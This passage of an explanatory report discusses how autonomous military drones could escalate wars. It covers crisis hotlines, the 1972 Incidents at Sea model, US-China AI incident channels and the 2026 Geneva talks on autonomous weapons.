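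Paul Scharre, who warned of a "flash war", nevertheless argued in 2021 that "arms race" was the wrong term for the competition in AI. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that rivals can count, and that military spending on it was growing far more slowly than spending in real arms races. His point about the technology still holds, but his point about spending would be much harder to defend if Congress approved anything close to the Pentagon's request.

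### Small wars as testing grounds

Militaries prove new weapons in combat, and most combat takes place in smaller wars. Researchers counted 61 conflicts in 2024 that involved at least one state, the most since their records began in 1946. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues asked whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely as AI improves. They count the war in Ukraine as a smaller war because one side is not a great power.

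Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that small wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Ukraine and Russia have cut the time needed to develop a new system from years to months, and other countries copy what works. Iran applies lessons from its drones that Russia fires at Ukraine to the models it supplies to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kempkey and colleagues consider it an open question whether this makes a great-power war more likely. The answer depends on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, and on whether the competition takes place within an existing rivalry, where past arms races were most dangerous.

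American policy now relies on this kind of testing. Military Times reports that Project Agincourt will try out systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, to decide which to expand. This gives the Pentagon a reason to want its newest systems in any war already under way, before it knows how they behave in combat, though it doesn't mean that anyone would start a war to test a drone.

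The other path is direct: great powers back opposite sides in a small war and end up fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues write the probability as a product,

$$P = R_{\text{war}} \times R_{\text{inv}} \times R_{\text{esc}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de}}),$$

where the terms are the rate of small wars, the share that draw in rival great powers, the share of those in which pressure to escalate builds up, and the share of those that diplomacy defuses. They judge which way each term is moving but give no values. Invented ones show why the last term matters most. If one small war in five draws in rivals, one in five of those becomes dangerous, and diplomats defuse 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, then one small war in 500 leads to a great-power war. If diplomats defuse only 90 per cent, the risk doubles to one in 250.

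The obvious objection is that the superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of Cold War conflicts, and none led to open war between them. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the pressure to escalate was real and that people contained it, sometimes barely. In 41 per cent of the 58 cases in one study, a great power's commitment to defend an ally failed to stop the adversary from escalating. The absence of a superpower war is also weaker evidence than it seems. If there were 50 proxy wars and each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still be about a 1 in 13 chance that none did.

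On their account, four things contained the pressure: direct communication between the superpowers, hours in which to decide, nuclear red lines that both sides recognised, and the distance between a patron and the forces it armed. Autonomous weapons most clearly threaten the time to decide. They could also reduce the distance, because if a patron's engineers wrote the software and update it every week, its rival has less reason to believe that the local army acted on its own when it struck the rival's advisers. But Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 shows how deniable forces can keep a conflict limited, and cheap drones without markings are easy to deny. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the direct path is somewhat likely to raise the risk of a great-power war, perhaps by only a little.

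## Crisis communication and international rules

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. American carriers launched aircraft to help, and Soviet ships shadowing the fleet could see them heading towards Egypt, which Moscow supported. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow, a teleprinter link set up after the Cuban missile crisis, to explain that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Moscow replied that it had passed the message to Cairo.

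Johnson knew what he had ordered, and neither superpower had hit the other. Two governments whose autonomous weapons are already exchanging fire are in a worse position, because each may have to find out what its own weapons have done before it can explain their actions.

### A crisis, hour by hour

Suppose the border war has lasted a week and both governments still want to keep it inside the strip. At six in the morning a southern drone burns a water-treatment plant 60 kilometres beyond the strip, killing 12 northern workers. The southern army has been launching drones all night and has no radio contact with any of them.

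The southern government hears about the strike from northern television and spends the first hour trying to find out whether anyone ordered it. Its launch records show the target categories and search areas but not what the drone detected, and the north has the wreckage. A flight recorder would help if it stored the drone's position and the image the software acted on. Armies would object that the enemy could learn how the software works from a captured recorder. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving each recorder its own encryption key, so that the south could release one key without exposing the rest of the fleet.

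The north would also want proof that the south had not rewritten its orders afterwards. Before each launch, the southern army could give a neutral country a digital fingerprint of the mission file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. This would show what the file contained, but not that the drone had run it. Both sides would have to arrange all of this before the crisis.

By seven the southern government is fairly sure that the strike was a mistake and has to tell the north. Hotlines exist for this purpose, but governments don't always use them. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India acknowledged the accident only two days later, after Pakistan had announced the crash. Nobody died and Pakistan did not retaliate. In February 2023, after an American fighter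 shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline therefore needs a duty officer at each end with standing orders to answer and to report accidents. Operators of the Washington–Moscow link sent each other test messages every hour to check that it worked.

The north must also believe the message. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the strike was an accident. If 90 per cent of honest governments would deny having ordered it, but so would 60 per cent of attackers, a denial raises that chance only to 39 per cent. The south could instead reveal where its other drones are searching, how fast they fly and when they will run out of power, which would help the north shoot them down. If half of honest governments would do this but only one attacker in 50, the chance of an accident rises to

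$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 91 \text{ per cent}.$$

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a message is more convincing if sending it would harm a liar. The southern army would need to decide in advance which details it could reveal, since an officer is unlikely to get permission to share them at seven in the morning.

At eight the south decides to stop. Its launch crews obey immediately, but drones that took off just before eight can search until ten. If one hits a northern depot at half past nine, the north may conclude that the pause was a trick. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, compares this problem to the Battle of New Orleans. British and American troops fought it in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not reached them. The southern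 government should announce when the last of its drones will stop searching, and the two sides should already have agreed that a strike before then does not break a ceasefire. With 20-minute timers on the drones, the danger would last 20 minutes instead of two hours.

The north cannot see whether southern officers have changed a software setting, so the south should promise something visible, such as no launches within 50 kilometres of the strip. Radar will miss some small drones, so neutral monitors could help. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe monitored the ceasefire line in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 with patrols, cameras and drones. It recorded huge numbers of violations but had no power to stop them, and its own drones were jammed and shot at.

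Even this fairly efficient response takes two hours. By then, each side in the earlier exchange with multipliers of 1.1 and ten-minute rounds would be launching about 214 strikes a round. Phone calls are too slow to contain that, so an automatic pause or a rate limit has to do so first. The call can then help keep the exchange from starting again.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Diplomats call arrangements such as hotlines confidence-building measures: agreed practices that lower the risk of misreading between rivals. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is one of the most admired. In the 1960s the two navies had harassed each other so persistently that ships collided and aircraft flew dangerously low over decks. The agreement set these rules for the high seas:

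- Ships near each other must stay well clear to avoid collisions, and ships watching a foreign fleet must not get in its way.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Pilots must not simulate attacks either, or perform stunts over ships.
- Ships must use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres and to warn that submarines are exercising nearby.
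- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft.
- The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

American officials reported far fewer serious incidents after the agreement. Relations between the superpowers were also improving in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not be the only cause, but its design helps explain the decline. The rules covered behaviour that a captain could see from his own bridge. Neither navy had to give up a weapon or stay out of any part of the high seas. Both had crews at risk, and naval officers could settle complaints among themselves without a public dispute each time.

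Similar agreements have worked less well between the United States and China. CNAS notes that the two countries signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents between their ships and aircraft have continued. A shared wish to avoid collisions probably matters more than the wording of an agreement.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

CNAS proposes considering an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model, mainly for aircraft and ships. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around foreign forces. It could also include advance information about deployments in disputed areas, regular consultation between the armed forces, and a hotline for incidents. It would not have to be legally binding. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, also suggested building on the 1972 agreement, so the idea has had some support on both sides.

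The main attraction of a drone agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement is that each side can observe how the other's drones behave, even though it can't inspect their software. For example, a ship's radar can show whether a drone has broken a rule against flying directly at crewed ships. The 1972 agreement's notices of activities that endanger shipping, ban on simulated attacks and yearly meetings would also carry over easily.

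The duty to stay "well clear" would be harder to transfer to autonomous weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed distance in 1972, but the Americans refused, so the agreement left the distance to each captain's judgement. Software needs a number or some other precise rule. Under a 500-metre limit, an enemy drone could circle a ship at 510 metres all day without breaking the rule, though a captain might reasonably treat this as harassment.

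Watching a drone also shows only how its software acts in situations that have already arisen. A drone may keep its distance for a year and still have an instruction to attack once 40 strikes have landed on its own side. Its owner could install new software overnight. A good record is therefore useful evidence about ordinary patrols but little help in predicting what the drone will do in a crisis.

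If states can't agree on common rules, CNAS suggests that a government could announce its own, such as that its drones will fire only if fired on first. If every state did this and every drone obeyed, no exchange would start. In the strike model, with no baseline strikes and multipliers of 1.1, one mistaken strike would draw 1.1 strikes in reply on average, then 1.21, and so on. The 49th reply would be the first to exceed 100 strikes, after about eight hours at ten minutes per reply, compared with 80 minutes with a baseline of ten. The exchange would still be unstable, but governments would have several more hours to use the hotline.

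The proposal suits peacetime and tense patrols much better than war. For centuries, prize law governed how warships stopped and seized merchant ships. In the First World War, submarines could not follow its rules without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. An army fighting for its survival would be equally tempted to break any rule that made its drones easy targets. In the border war, the agreement could help mainly outside the strip, where both governments still have a reason to act as if they were at peace.

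### Closed areas, markings and shared tests

Rivals could agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain places, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner route. Closed areas address target drift more directly than any other measure here. If both sides had closed everything outside the strip to autonomous weapons, the drone that burned the water plant would clearly have broken the agreement, whatever location its software had calculated. Each side could check compliance by looking at where strikes landed. The northern strike on the substation would still have been allowed because an officer approved it. An agreement meant to contain escalation should therefore cover all strikes in the closed area, whether a person or a machine selected the target.

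India and China offer some evidence that limits like this can hold during a clash. Under agreements from 1996 and 2005, their troops generally avoid using firearms along the disputed border. When fighting broke out in 2020, soldiers killed one another with clubs and stones. CNAS judges that the practice probably reduced the number of deaths. Agreeing on the boundaries of a closed area is hardest in disputed territory, because a government may fear that keeping its weapons out would weaken its claim to the land.

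Marking autonomous drones is less promising. An army could use paint, lights or a radio signal to show that a drone is operating autonomously, so that the enemy doesn't read its every move as a message from the government. But nothing forces the owner to mark drones truthfully, and many drones switch modes during a flight. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal. In wartime, markings would also help enemy gunners find the drones.

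Telling a rival that autonomous boats will enter a disputed bay next week takes little effort and removes one source of surprise. Such notice is useful for deployments planned days ahead, but not for attacks, which a military will not announce.

Governments could also publish how they test their weapons, or agree on common standards. This should reduce accidents such as the water-plant strike, but CNAS acknowledges that better testing also makes the enemy's weapons more effective as well as safer. Testing each side's software separately would also miss spirals between the two systems, as it would have with the two booksellers.

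Some of these measures are easier to verify than others. A rule that requires human approval is almost impossible to check from outside. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval may look identical to one that does not, and its owner can change the setting in seconds. Rules about where drones fly, when they stop and what they hit are much easier to check, and they are also the rules that matter most for escalation.

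### What governments have promised

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States issued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Breaking Defense (2023) describes it as a non-binding set of best practices based on Pentagon policies and covering all military uses of AI. Under the November 2023 version, states that join agree to test their systems, train staff to avoid automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but neither China nor Russia had. Its measures would help each army control its own weapons, but it sets up no hotline or procedure for two armies whose systems are reacting to each other.

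The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this. A year later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment covers the most dangerous step in escalation, but it was easy to make because neither country is known to have wanted to give up that control. A president could still base the decision on warnings from software, and conventional strikes could still bring the two countries to the point where they face it.

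#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" with China. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but called it a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

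By mid-November the US-China alert channel was still under development. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says it would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying either side could promptly warn the other. That would suit an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, if the victim had been Chinese. Nobody has said whether the channel would cover the most likely military accident, in which a drone attacks the wrong ship because of an error by a small image classifier.

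After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and neither government has explained how it would work.

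The word "major" leaves a large gap. In the border war, a human approved the strike on the repair yard, and nobody would call the launch of a few drones a major operation. The war escalated through a series of small strikes, so both armies could have kept this promise all day. The understanding is still useful as a limit on the worst case, such as software starting a missile campaign by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, widen or prolong a war are still lacking, and called for developing them before "paying a terrible price".

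At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Each of its protocols restricts a type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and binds only the states that join that protocol. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

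On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a list of "elements" for a future document on autonomous weapons. The elements call for responsible human command, for suitable limits on an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and for ways to deactivate a weapon where feasible. A five-day review conference in November ran through its final night and, on the morning of 21 November, gave the experts two more years to write the document.

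Governments had come with very different plans, which 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out:

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new, binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
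| Decision | A document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The experts' 2028 report will recommend whether the document should become a binding protocol, and they must agree on that recommendation by consensus too. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

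#### Who wants what, and why

The United States argues that states can update a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also says that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. In 2023 American officials also feared that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obeyed it. The argument about speed is a good one, since the experts have been meeting for longer than some of the weapons have existed. But a non-binding document gives a government less reason to trust that its rival will keep requiring human approval, and this distrust is one of the main pressures to delegate decisions to weapons.

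Russia also opposes binding rules and argues that existing law is enough. According to LB.ua, the Guardian reported that Russia had actively dragged out the talks.

The treaty's supporters want to act before armies depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of unlawful killings and a lack of accountability for them, and accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument halfway through the conference. According to LB.ua, Ukraine, which is putting AI guidance on as many drones as it can, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

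The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict, with restrictions on the rest. It is concerned that armies cannot reliably protect civilians from weapons whose effects they cannot foresee or limit. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft elements for capturing areas of agreement. By November the ICRC had noted that the experts agreed on general principles but on neither ban, and it called the conference a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more hopeful, telling reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", as A News reports.

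Supporters could also take the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge negotiations in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty from the Assembly could therefore pass easily, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might never join it.

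#### How much the rules would do about escalation

Most of the Geneva proposals concern whether a single attack is lawful and who is responsible for it, but an exchange can escalate even when every attack in it is lawful. The elements also leave out attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing, so they would cover the southern army's drones but not the northern army's planning program, whose recommendations an officer approves.

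The agreed limits on area, duration and target type would still help, because they also keep a drone inside the strip and shorten the wait after a ceasefire. The limit on an operation's scale could become a strike budget, although each army would presumably set its own. Such limits can work even if a rival never joins, because in the strike model a rate limit on one side was enough to stop the growth.

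The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could do more to prevent unintended escalation, depending on how states define "unpredictable". If an army only has to predict how its drone behaves on a test range, the weapons on both sides of an escalation spiral could pass. Very few autonomous weapons would qualify for use beyond the front line if armies had to predict how they behave against an enemy system that is adapting to them, so the major military powers are unlikely to accept that definition.
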